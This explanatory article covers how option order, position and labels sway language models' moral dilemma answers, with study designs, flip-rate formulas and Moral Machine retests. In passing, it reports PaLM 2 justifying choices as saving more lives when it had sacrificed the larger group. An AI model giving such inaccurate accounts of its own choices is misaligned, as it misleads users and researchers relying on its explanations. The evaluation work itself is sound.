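# Option order and position effects in language models' moral dilemma choices

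## What does it mean for option order to affect a moral choice?

Researchers often study the moral views a language model picked up in training by giving it a dilemma and asking it to choose between two listed actions. Sometimes the model's choice changes when the researchers reverse the order of the actions. Psychologists and computer scientists call this an order effect. It is a problem because an action's place in a list has no bearing on whether the action is right.

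In an invented example, a driverless wagon is rolling towards five track workers, and a man is standing on a trapdoor in the bridge above the line. Opening the trapdoor would drop him in front of the wagon, killing him and saving the five. A researcher asks a model twice, in separate conversations, whether to open the trapdoor.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option (A) | Open the trapdoor | Leave the trapdoor shut |
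| Option (B) | Leave the trapdoor shut | Open the trapdoor |
| Model's answer | A | A |
| Model's justification | One death is a lesser loss than five, and the right act saves the most lives. | Opening it would make the man's death a tool, and nobody may use a person merely as a means. |

The model has given the same letter twice and so endorsed opposite acts. Either justification (the reasons a model writes for its choice) would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version. The wording is close to what real models write. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B approves of diverting a trolley because that saves the most lives, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects pushing a stranger off a footbridge because it treats him as a mere means. Those two models were answering different dilemmas, so neither contradicted itself. The invented model applies both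 principles to one dilemma, even though only the order of the options changed. A later section covers whether real models ever mention such an influence in their justifications.

### How a model comes to print "A"

The question in the example is a forced choice, a format in which the model must pick one of the listed options, usually with a single word or letter. This format is still common. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents two situations as "Situation 1" and "Situation 2", asks which is morally worse, and tells the model to "respond with only a number". The study used both orders of every pair, which the paper describes as standard practice.

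A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software then selects one. In a forced choice, nearly everything hangs on one such selection. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.54, "B" 0.36, and all other tokens together 0.10. Researchers who can see these numbers usually drop the remainder and rescale the two labels, here to 0.60 and 0.40. (Many current models write out some reasoning before the answer, and then each token of the reasoning comes about in the same way.)

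The temperature setting controls how the software selects tokens. At temperature 1, it draws them in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so the model above would answer "A" in about 54 of every 100 runs, or about 60 of every 100 runs that produce one of the two labels. At temperature 0.5, the more likely token is chosen more often, and "A" rises to about 69 of every 100 runs that produce a label. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer is always "A".

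Temperature affects how order effects appear in a model's answers. If a model's probability of opening the trapdoor is 0.52 when that option is listed first and 0.48 when it is listed second, this small shift reverses its choice at temperature 0. A second model's probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.55, a shift ten times as large, but its choice at temperature 0 would stay the same. At temperature 1, answers can vary even when the order doesn't change. A model that picks one option 60% of the time will give different answers in 48% of pairs of runs on the same prompt, so one changed answer is weak evidence of an order effect. Researchers who work at temperature 1 therefore ask each question many times.

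Reading the probabilities directly seems to avoid both problems, but treating them like the spread of answers in a human survey is an assumption that needs checking, as Kang (2026) points out in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. In a pilot on one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 question pairs that the model answered directly, so they showed little beyond its top answer.

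### Outcome, position and label

An option's outcome, position and label are easy to confuse. The outcome is what the option says will be done, such as opening the trapdoor. The position is the option's place in the list, and the label is its name, such as A, B, Case 1 or Case 2. A moral view concerns outcomes, so a model that holds one firmly should pick the same outcome regardless of its position or label.

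A position effect occurs when an option's position changes which outcome the model chooses, and a label effect occurs when its label does. The two can't be separated in the trapdoor example because (A) always comes first, so the model may favour either the first option it reads or the letter A. To find out which, a researcher would have to print "(B) Open the trapdoor" above "(A) Leave the trapdoor shut" and check whether the model's choice follows the position or the letter. "Order effect" is the safer term for studies that haven't run a test like this.

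Labels alone affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". In Kang's pilot, some results also depended on which label stood for which answer.

Order effects can also favour the last-listed option. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports order and label effects that are mostly small in the models it covers, except in OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. That model favoured the first-listed option by as much as 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in open form. It favoured the last-listed option by up to 12.9 points in a forced choice and up to 23.3 points in yes-no questions. A model may therefore favour the first option in one question format but not in another. The next section covers how studies measure order effects and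 separate them from a real preference for an outcome.

### The MoralChoice scenarios

The MoralChoice dataset, introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), set the pattern for testing moral choices with the options in both orders. It contains 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver nearing a pedestrian on the road can slow down or accelerate. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions have drawbacks. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help in ending her life.

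Both sets are based on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, including "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty". For the low-ambiguity set, OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted 1,142 scenarios. The researchers removed duplicates, three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and a majority vote decided which scenarios to keep. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each rule, then used an older OpenAI model to generate about 2,000 on the same pattern and removed those that were repetitive or incoherent.

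They then put every scenario to 28 models in three question forms. The model was asked to answer "A" or "B" in the first, to repeat its preferred action word for word in the second, and to say yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other in the third. Each form presented the actions in both orders, giving six prompts per scenario. The researchers varied the prompts because they wanted to measure the model's choice between the actions regardless of wording, and earlier work had shown that models tend to favour what they read last and tokens that are common in their training text.

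In the researchers' low-ambiguity set, Action 1 is the better action in all 687 scenarios. If they had always listed it first, a model that answered "A" to everything would have earned a perfect moral score. With the order reversed, the same model would have chosen the worse action every time. Presenting each scenario equally often in both orders, which is called counterbalancing, gives this model a score of 50%.

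But a model that chooses at random would also score 50%. Shi and Scherrer (2024) explain in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* that a model that always takes the first option differs because it is highly certain each time but inconsistent across prompts. Detecting this difference requires looking at the two orders separately and sampling answers with some randomness. Scherrer and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, with ten answers per prompt in the high-ambiguity set and five in the low-ambiguity set. They showed in a side experiment that at temperature 0, the data no longer capture a model's uncertainty within a prompt, only its inconsistency between prompts.

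In the yes-no form, swapping the actions also changes which one "yes" endorses. A model that tends to say yes will therefore look sensitive to order even if position doesn't affect its choices.

Scherrer and colleagues found that several 2023 models, including Cohere's command-medium and four early OpenAI models, were sensitive to option order in all three question forms. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 mostly newer models on 302 of Scherrer and colleagues' high-ambiguity scenarios, again with three forms, two orders and ten repetitions. The 2023 models had mostly split close to evenly between the two options, but in 19 of the 22 models the median probability of breaking the moral rule was below one half, and newer releases tended to lean further towards keeping it. These figures average over both orders, so they don't measure how far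 order moves a model's choice on any one scenario.

### Case order and argument order

"Order effect" has at least two other meanings in research on moral judgment, and evidence about either does not necessarily apply to option order.

Case order is the sequence in which a respondent meets whole questions or dilemmas. Kang cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest if the question about him came first, and 57% if it followed the same question about Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that case order also affected judgments about moral dilemmas, and that it shifted professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. As they recount in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*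 (2015), people more often judged two ways of sacrificing one person to save five, pushing the person off a footbridge and flipping a switch, to be morally equivalent if they read the footbridge case first.

MoralChoice rules out effects of case order by putting each question to the model in a fresh conversation. Other studies of models leave open whether case order affects the answers. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested dilemmas about honesty one at a time, and it states that it did not examine whether presenting several in a row would shift the answers.

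Argument order is the sequence of the reasons for and against an action. The largest recent test is *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A scripted user described a situation, gave one reason for an action and one against it, then asked what to do. The models replied in free text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every reply, including its own, from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

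Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. On average, the later reason had more influence, but this effect was statistically significant only when the reasons came in separate turns of the conversation. The researchers also varied the number of turns, added irrelevant remarks about the weather, and had the user state an opinion. The weather remarks did not affect any of the four models' recommendations, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly towards the user's opinion, but no model met every criterion.

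The 13 to 22% does not measure the effect of option order, because these models never chose from a list, so there were no labels and no first or second option. When the reasons came in separate turns, the model replied to one before it saw the other, and that reply became part of the text it was continuing. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that a user who raises an objection late may also be hinting at a view. They ran each conversation at temperature 0 with a single random seed, but commercial models are not perfectly repeatable even then, so some of the reversals may be noise.

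Order can also mean the order of parts within the model's reply. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that features of the prompt changed whom a model blamed, including whether the model wrote its verdict before or after its explanation.

### Why a single answer misleads

Order effects most obviously undermine surveys of models' values. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 described itself as "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs, but as "strongly liberal" in 99.3% when the list of political orientations was reversed. It was nearly always choosing the last option. The model is obsolete and the question was not a dilemma, but the same mistake is still possible. A researcher who asked the question a thousand times in one order would have reported a very precise estimate of a political leaning that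 the model did not have. Detecting the error requires a second order, because repeating the first only reproduces it.

People who ask a model for advice are less able than researchers to notice an order effect, since they normally ask once, in whatever order the options occurred to them. The advice can also influence their judgment. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used transcripts in which ChatGPT advised sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, in response to questions that differed only in wording. Participants' judgments moved with the advice they read, whether or not it came with an argument. ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on that dilemma, which is famous enough for it to recognise, but users' own dilemmas will rarely be so well known.

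When software sends a model two options and acts on the letter it returns, no reader is there to become suspicious, and nothing shows what the model would have chosen in the other order. A test in a related field, social bias, gives an idea of how much this can matter. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the model could answer a question or abstain by choosing "unknown", and the researchers rotated the options through every position. Using one fixed order would have misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of items the model switched between answering and abstaining purely because the options had moved.

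## How do studies tell a pull towards a position from a preference for an outcome?

Reversing two labelled options usually changes both the position and the label of each action. Zhou, Guo and colleagues separated position from label in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) by rearranging every MoralChoice scenario in three ways. The twelve models they tested are now obsolete, but the method works on any model.

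One of their examples is the mother who asks for help ending her life. In a text swap, the two actions trade places and the letters stay where they are. In a label swap, the letters trade places and the actions stay. In a line swap, each action moves together with its letter. Zhou and colleagues call these Context Swap, Option Swap and Full Swap. The last three columns of the table give the choices of three imaginary models, each following one simple rule.

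| Version | First line | Second line | Always takes the first line | Always answers "A" | Always refuses to assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Refuse | B. Assist | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Text swap | A. Assist | B. Refuse | Assist | Assist | Refuse |
| Label swap | B. Refuse | A. Assist | Refuse | Assist | Refuse |
| Line swap | B. Assist | A. Refuse | Assist | Refuse | Refuse |

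The text swap, the standard test in earlier work, can't distinguish a model that follows position from one that follows the letter, since both change their choice. The other two swaps can, because a model that follows position keeps its choice under the label swap and changes it under the line swap, while a model that follows the letter does the opposite.

Real models rarely follow one rule, so it helps to work with probabilities. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.7 when refusing is on the first line with the letter B, 0.3 when it is on the second line with the letter A, and 0.5 in the other two versions. Averaged over the letters, the model refuses with probability 0.6 when refusing comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, a position effect of 0.2. Averaged over the positions, it refuses with probability 0.4 when refusing is labelled A and 0.6 when it is labelled B, a label effect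 of the same size. In an ordinary list, where A always comes first, the two effects cancel and the text swap shows no difference (0.5 in both orders), so a researcher needs all four versions to find them.

The method has two small confounds. A list that starts with B looks odd, and a model may react to that oddness. The instruction above the options is also "Respond solely with A or B" in every version, so it always mentions A first, which could cause some of the apparent label effect.

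Zhou and colleagues scored each model's consistency on each swap as the share of scenarios where it chose the same action before and after. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, Llama-2-13b scored 18.7% on the text swap, 10.7% on the label swap and 90.0% on the line swap, as expected of a model that nearly always answers "B".

They then condensed the three scores into one index of position bias and one of label bias, but these indices are less reliable than the scores themselves for separating position from label. The position index measures how far the label-swap score lies from the other two scores. A model that chooses only by letter would score 0% on the label swap and 100% on the line swap, so its position index would be large even though position doesn't affect its choices. Llama-2-13b scored high on both indices.

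### What the flip rate leaves out

Many studies report a flip rate, the share of items on which the chosen outcome changes between two versions of a prompt. It equals 100% minus the consistency score. It is easy to calculate, and it suits dilemmas because it needs no correct answer. But when a model's answers vary from run to run, the flip rate includes random changes as well as those caused by option order.

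Let p₁ be the probability that a model chooses an outcome when that outcome comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. If a researcher draws one answer in each order, independently, the choice changes with probability

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

The first term covers runs in which the model chooses the outcome only when it comes first, and the second covers runs in which the model chooses it only when it comes second. An indifferent model that ignores order has p₁ = p₂ = 0.5 and flips 50% of the time. A model with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.4 flips 58% of the time. These flip rates are close, even though order has a large effect on the second model and none on the first.

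Two other numbers describe the models better. The position pull, p₁ − p₂, is how much more often a model chooses an outcome when it comes first than when it comes second. It is the same whichever outcome the researcher tracks, and a negative pull means the model favours the last option. The stance, p₁ + p₂ − 1, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the model chooses both outcomes equally often across the two orders.

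| p₁ | p₂ | Flip rate, order reversed | Flip rate, same order repeated | Position pull | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 58% | 33% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The third model has the same flip rate as the indifferent one, but it clearly tends to choose against the outcome and never chooses it when it is listed second.

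The flip rate can be corrected with the fourth column, which shows how often the answer changes when the researcher asks twice in the same order, averaged over the two orders. Subtracting this baseline from the flip rate leaves exactly (p₁ − p₂)², the square of the position pull. For the model at 0.9 and 0.4, that is 58% minus 33%, or 25%, which equals 0.5 squared. A study that reports a flip rate at temperature 1 without this baseline has not shown an order effect. The squaring also makes small effects hard to detect from flip rates, because a pull of 0.1 adds only one percentage point.

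A flip rate also doesn't show which position a model favours. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out how the flip rate and the direction of the pull are related. Suppose a researcher asks 100 two-option questions once in each order, and the chosen outcome changes on 20 of them. On the 80 stable questions, the model chose each position once, so any imbalance between positions comes from the other 20. If the model took the first option both times on 15 of those and the last option both times on 5, then 110 of its 200 answers, or 55%, fall on the first option. If the 20 questions split evenly, the share is exactly 50%, and a researcher who looked only at totals would see no order effect. If only 10 questions changed, all towards the first option, the share would again be 55%. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the flip rate together with a measure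 of how unevenly the changed answers fall across positions.

A model's flip rate and its lean towards one position can vary independently. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests how a model compares pairs of statements in political science, found flip rates of 8.8% in one study and 8.5% in another. The model leaned towards the second statement in the first study but barely leaned either way in the second. Repeating identical requests changed only 1.4% of its choices, so randomness explains few of the flips. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model's flip rate on questions with correct answers stayed at about 54% under two ways of asking, while a measure of how much its accuracy depended on the position of the correct answer fell from 5.56 to 0.81.

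### When counterbalancing hides the problem

The models in the first and last rows of the table above both have a stance of zero. As with MoralChoice, a counterbalanced average can't distinguish an indifferent model from one that always takes the first option.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so it chose each side exactly half the time. Claude Fable 5 chose the same side of that dilemma 93% of the time, whichever letter it carried. Studies often summarise such data with an index of how decided a model is, calculated as the average size of its stance regardless of direction. A model that always picks the same letter scores as undecided on that index.

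Won and colleagues propose finding the letter the model gave most often in each order of a dilemma's options, and counting the dilemma as locked if the letter is the same in both. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin would tie 10–10 in about 18% of sets of 20 answers, and ties don't count as locked. It would have a most common letter in both orders on about 68% of dilemmas, and the letters would match on half of those, so about 34% of dilemmas would look locked by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and a coin-tossing model would reach at least 11 less than 2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, and a coin-tossing model would reach at least 9 about 12% of the time, so Won and colleagues leave its case undecided.

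This behaviour is called position lock, but the check records only which letter the model chooses, so it can't show whether the model is following the letter B or the second line. Finding out would require swapping the labels, so that B is on the first line.

### Huang's crossed design

Yes-no questions make the problem harder. A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve of opening the trapdoor? Answer yes or no" may be rejecting the act, or it may favour the word "no" or whichever answer the prompt mentions last. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, made the most elaborate attempt so far to separate these influences. The first version appeared in July 2026, and a later revision enlarged the study and changed its main conclusion.

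The basic design crosses the polarity of the question with the printed order of the answers ("yes or no" against "no or yes"), which gives four prompts for each dilemma. Huang reverses the polarity by changing only the word "approve" to "oppose".

A model that treats approving and opposing as opposites should say "yes" to one about as often as it says "no" to the other, so its two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For each printed order, the usual contrast measures the departure from this:

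d = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1.

A negative d means too many "no" answers. With one value of d for each order, the split is

word term = (d with yes first + d with no first) / 2

position term = (d with yes first − d with no first) / 2.

The contrast equals the word term plus the position term for the ordinary "yes or no" prompt, and the word term minus the position term when the order is reversed.

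In an invented example using the trapdoor case, a model shown "yes" first answers "yes" to the "approve" question with probability 0.50 and to the "oppose" question with probability 0.26, so d is −0.24. With "no" first, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, so d is 0. A study that used only the first order would therefore report a clear bias towards "no" that a study using only the second would miss. The formula gives a word term of −0.12 and a position term of −0.12, which means the model is equally biased towards the word "no" and towards the answer printed last. These biases add up when "no" comes last and cancel when it comes first. The model's stance is the gap between its "yes" rates for approving and opposing, averaged over the two orders. Here it is 0.20 in favour of opening the trapdoor.

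The word term still combines the word "no" with the negative verdict it expresses, so Huang added neutral labels as a third factor. One prompt might ask for "A" for yes or "B" for no, and its partner swaps the two letters. Crossing polarity, label and printed order gives eight prompts. Averaging over the other factors gives separate estimates of the pull towards a letter, towards the answer printed first, and towards saying yes whichever letter stands for it. Huang repeated this with other pairs of labels, including 1 and 2, and plus and minus signs.

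The conclusion that changed was about the last of these pulls, towards the verdict itself. In the first version, this pull was close to zero for every frontier model. The revision tested more models, and the pull reached +0.42 for GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off. Huang then checked whether the result depended on the words "approve" and "oppose" by asking a full question about the opposite action instead of changing one word. The pull fell to +0.13, with an interval that included zero. The two verbs may not be perfect opposites, since someone can decline to approve of an act without opposing it. Huang acknowledges that forced yes-no answers can't fully separate such neutrality from inconsistency.

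The revised study covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It tests them in 23 configurations, most of which differ in how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. Each model faced 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from earlier research by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which also supplies human answers for comparison. Each of the 1,353,104 calls started a fresh conversation, and nearly all used the default temperature of 1. About 1.22 million calls asked binary questions built from 226 templates. The rest asked for numerical ratings of how acceptable an action was, or for a free-text decision.

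Most of the binary questions ask for yes or no, or for a letter that stands for one of them. "Position" in the formula above therefore means where an answer word appears in the instruction. Only 13 of the 226 templates list two actions as options A and B, and only those give direct evidence about option order as MoralChoice tests it.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Refusals can lead even a carefully designed study to a wrong answer. Most studies drop the replies in which a model refuses to choose and calculate probabilities from the rest. Suppose a model gets a dilemma 20 times in each order. When an outcome is listed first, the model chooses it 8 times, chooses the alternative twice and refuses 10 times. When the same outcome is listed second, the model chooses each option 10 times. With refusals dropped, the outcome's share is 80% when listed first and 50% when listed second, a pull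 of 30 percentage points towards the first position. As a share of all calls, the figures are 40% and 50%, a pull of 10 points towards the second position. Neither calculation is clearly right, so a study should report refusals separately for each order.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on how researchers access it. Won and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 74 of 720 calls (10.3%) through Anthropic's API. The refusals included the objection that a one-letter answer would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. The same model never refused through Anthropic's command-line client. In a separate run, adding a system prompt typical of software agents cut its refusals from 85 to none. To compare the two access routes, Won and colleagues excluded the refused calls and recalculated the results for each dilemma from the remaining answers.

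Huang excluded two dilemmas involving a vet from the main analysis because they drew so many refusals, leaving 18. For the crossed designs, the analysis uses only complete sets of prompts, so a missing answer in one order removes the rest of its set. This keeps the comparison balanced but can discard a lot of data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, only 542 of 1,728 sets remained. The program that read the replies had rejected 2,400 of them, and all but one of those contained a clear answer in bold or italics with a full stop inside the formatting. The losses fell mostly on dilemmas where the model's ratings were close to neutral. Huang repeated the analysis with a more tolerant program, and the direction of the results stayed the same.

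### Token probabilities and written answers

When researchers can read token probabilities, one call in each order gives them p₁ and p₂, from which they can calculate the position pull and stance without a flip rate. *Do large language models rank moral values?* used this method on five models. Commercial providers return only the most likely tokens, between 5 and 20 in this study, but the two labels accounted for at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 changed little.

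Rescaling is riskier when the labels hold a smaller share of the total probability. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.03 and "B" 0.01, and most of the rest goes to "I", it is probably about to write "I can't choose". Rescaling turns those figures into 75% for A, which looks like a confident choice. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token readings with the answers that models of that period went on to write. The readings often did not match the written answers, showed more bias towards particular options, and were least reliable on sensitive topics where refusals were likely.

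Models' answer probabilities can agree well with their sampled answers when the answer format is tightly constrained. Huang found correlations between the two of about 0.90 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and about 0.93 in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, both small open models.

The larger limitation today is that the method doesn't work on all models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide token probabilities, and switch off reasoning in the others, because the method reads the first token before any reasoning. Its results therefore describe how those models choose without deliberation. For a model that reasons first, researchers have to sample many complete answers in each order and accept the noise.

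### Confidence intervals

A model's repeated answers to the same dilemma tend to resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes a confidence interval too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls this error pseudoreplication and gives a standard formula for its size. The variance of an average is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be if the answers were independent, where n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. If a study asks 20 dilemmas 40 times each and the correlation is 0.8, the factor is 32.2. The 800 answers are then worth about 25 independent ones, and the correct interval is more than five times as wide as one that assumes independence.

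The mistake is hard to spot because it doesn't change the estimate itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point about its own data, where one set of 5,200 scored answers came from only eight distinct prompts.

In Huang's data, repeating a question in the same wording added little information. In the rating task, exact repeats gave identical answers 40% of the time, even at temperature 1. In the typical configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for only about 10% of the variation across equivalent wordings, and the wording accounted for the rest.

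The usual solution is to calculate the position pull for each dilemma, then base the confidence interval on how much the pull varies between dilemmas. A related method, clustered standard errors, uses all the answers at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that this method treats a cluster as one observation if its answers are perfectly correlated, and that the standard error stays the same if they are unrelated.

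Neither method can make up for a small number of dilemmas. *GYROval* cites a common rule of thumb that clustered intervals need about 50 clusters to be reliable, and Huang's main analysis has at most 18, despite its 1.35 million calls. In a simulation based on Huang's results, 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average, and only 63% of the time in the worst case. This shortfall hardly matters for Huang's largest effects, which are several times the half-width of their intervals, but Huang advises discounting any effect whose interval ends close to zero.

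## What happened when Moral Machine results were retested with the options swapped?

The Moral Machine is an online experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, and each visitor to the website chooses which. Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, after collecting 40 million decisions from around the world. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

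The scenarios vary along nine dimensions. Six are the characters' species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car swerves or drives straight.

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, rewrote the task as text for four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. In one scenario, Case 1 is that the car drives on and kills three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light. In Case 2, it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. The question is which case is better for autonomous driving, so answering "Case 1" spares the people in the car.

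Three of the models answered 50,000 scenarios each, and GPT-4 answered 10,000 because of its cost. Takemoto dropped the answers that chose neither case, which made up about 20% of Llama 2's answers and about 5% or less of the other models'.

### How the study measures a preference

Both Moral Machine studies summarise each dimension with an average marginal component effect. This is the average change in a group's chance of being spared when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. For gender, it is

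effect = P(spared, if women) − P(spared, if men).

If a model spares the women in 60% of the scenarios that set women against men, the effect is 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and zero means gender made no difference on average.

When every attribute appears equally often in both cases, this effect is the model's average stance on that dimension. But Takemoto didn't show the models each scenario in both orders. The method relies on chance to spread the attributes evenly over Case 1 and Case 2, which should work well with 50,000 scenarios if the program that generates them doesn't favour either position. The website for the human experiment also randomised which outcome appeared on the left of the screen, according to the documentation in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023).

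Takemoto found that most of the models shared the human preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, often in a stronger form. Oddly, all the models except Llama 2 mildly preferred to spare less fit people over athletes, and PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving the smaller group.

Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain these choices, using simpler scenarios in which both groups were pedestrians. It often wrote that its choice would result in fewer deaths. It gave this justification even when the groups were the same size or it had just sacrificed the larger one. Takemoto suggested that the model was overgeneralising from its training data.

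### The replication and three new prompts

Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, published in April 2025, began by repeating the Llama 2 experiment with Takemoto's code and settings. The model gave a usable answer in 79.8% of 50,000 scenarios, choosing Case 1 in 53% of those and Case 2 in 47%. Its apparent preferences were almost identical to those Takemoto had reported. It seemed to favour larger groups, the elderly, people of high status, the physically fit, men, passengers and people crossing illegally, and to prefer swerving.

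They then tested the model on the same scenarios in three other formats. Two were the label swap and text swap described in the previous section. The third kept the original order but renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)".

With the labels swapped, the model strongly favoured "Case 1" whatever it described. With letters as labels instead, it nearly always answered "(B)" or refused to choose. The change to letters also reversed almost all of its apparent moral preferences, including a preference for men, which became one for women.

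This last result puzzled Oh and Demberg, because a model that always answered "(B)" would have shown no preferences if the scenarios had been balanced. They checked how often each attribute appeared in each case and found that the scenarios were unbalanced.

### How a fixed answer turns into a set of values

In Takemoto's scenarios, "Case 1" spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore spare the larger group in 75% of these scenarios and the smaller group in 25%. Its effect would be 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50, which would look like a strong preference for saving more lives. Oh and Demberg's counts imply that the same model would also appear to have five other preferences.

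| "Case 1" spares | Number of scenarios | Scenarios where it spares the opposite group | Apparent effect if the model always answers "Case 1" | Same effect in the rebalanced scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 6,256 | 2,086 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Pets | 6,278 | 2,039 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Older people | 6,385 | 2,071 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| High-status people | 6,237 | 2,070 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Fitter people | 6,109 | 2,094 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
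| Men | 6,249 | 2,126 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

A model that always answered "Case 2" would get the same numbers with the signs reversed, so it would appear to favour smaller groups, humans, the young, people of low status, the less fit, and women.

Two other dimensions were worse because their option order never changed. Passengers were under the same option in all 24,831 scenarios that set them against pedestrians, and swerving was always assigned to one option. A model that always picked the same option would therefore have scored 1 or −1 on both dimensions, the strongest preference the scale allows. Only the comparison between legal and illegal crossing was balanced.

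A weaker pull has a smaller effect. Suppose a model answers "Case 1" with probability q, regardless of what the case describes, and that this answer spares a certain group in a share s of the scenarios. The apparent preference for that group is then

(2q − 1)(2s − 1).

With q = 1 and s = 0.75, this gives the 0.50 in the table. With q = 0.53, the rate at which Llama 2 chose Case 1 under the original prompt, it gives only 0.03. The lopsided scenarios can therefore explain the preferences found when the model always answered "(B)", but not any sizeable preference under the original prompt. Oh and Demberg say that the model predominantly chose Case 1 under that prompt, but 53% is too small a majority to support their explanation, unless the position bias was much stronger in some scenarios than in others.

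The imbalance may also explain the odd results for the other models. In the rebalanced scenarios, GPT-4 chose Case 2 59.4% of the time and Case 1 32.8%. If its bias towards Case 2 was equally strong in Takemoto's scenarios, the formula gives an artificial preference of about 0.14 for sparing less fit people. Takemoto reported a preference in the same direction, and Oh and Demberg found no clear preference on fitness after rebalancing. A bias towards Case 2 would also produce PaLM 2's apparent preferences for smaller groups, humans, low-status people, less fit people and women. Nobody retested PaLM 2, so this is a guess, but it would also explain why the model's justifications so often failed to match its choices.

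### The balanced rerun

Oh and Demberg corrected the program so that each attribute was equally likely to appear in either case. They then tested a wider set of models, all of which are now old, including two versions of OLMo, a small open model. OLMo-SFT, which was trained on example answers, chose Case 2 in 49,521 of 50,000 scenarios (99.04%). The version further trained on human preferences chose it in 95.79%. On most dimensions, both versions' effects were close to zero, as expected for a model that almost always gives the same answer.

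The one exception was that both OLMo models still showed a marked preference for sparing passengers over pedestrians. Oh and Demberg point out that OLMo-SFT spared the passengers all 237 times it chose Case 1 in a scenario of this kind. But there were about 25,000 such scenarios, so on a simple count these choices could produce an effect of only about 0.02. Something else in the scenarios or the calculation must have contributed.

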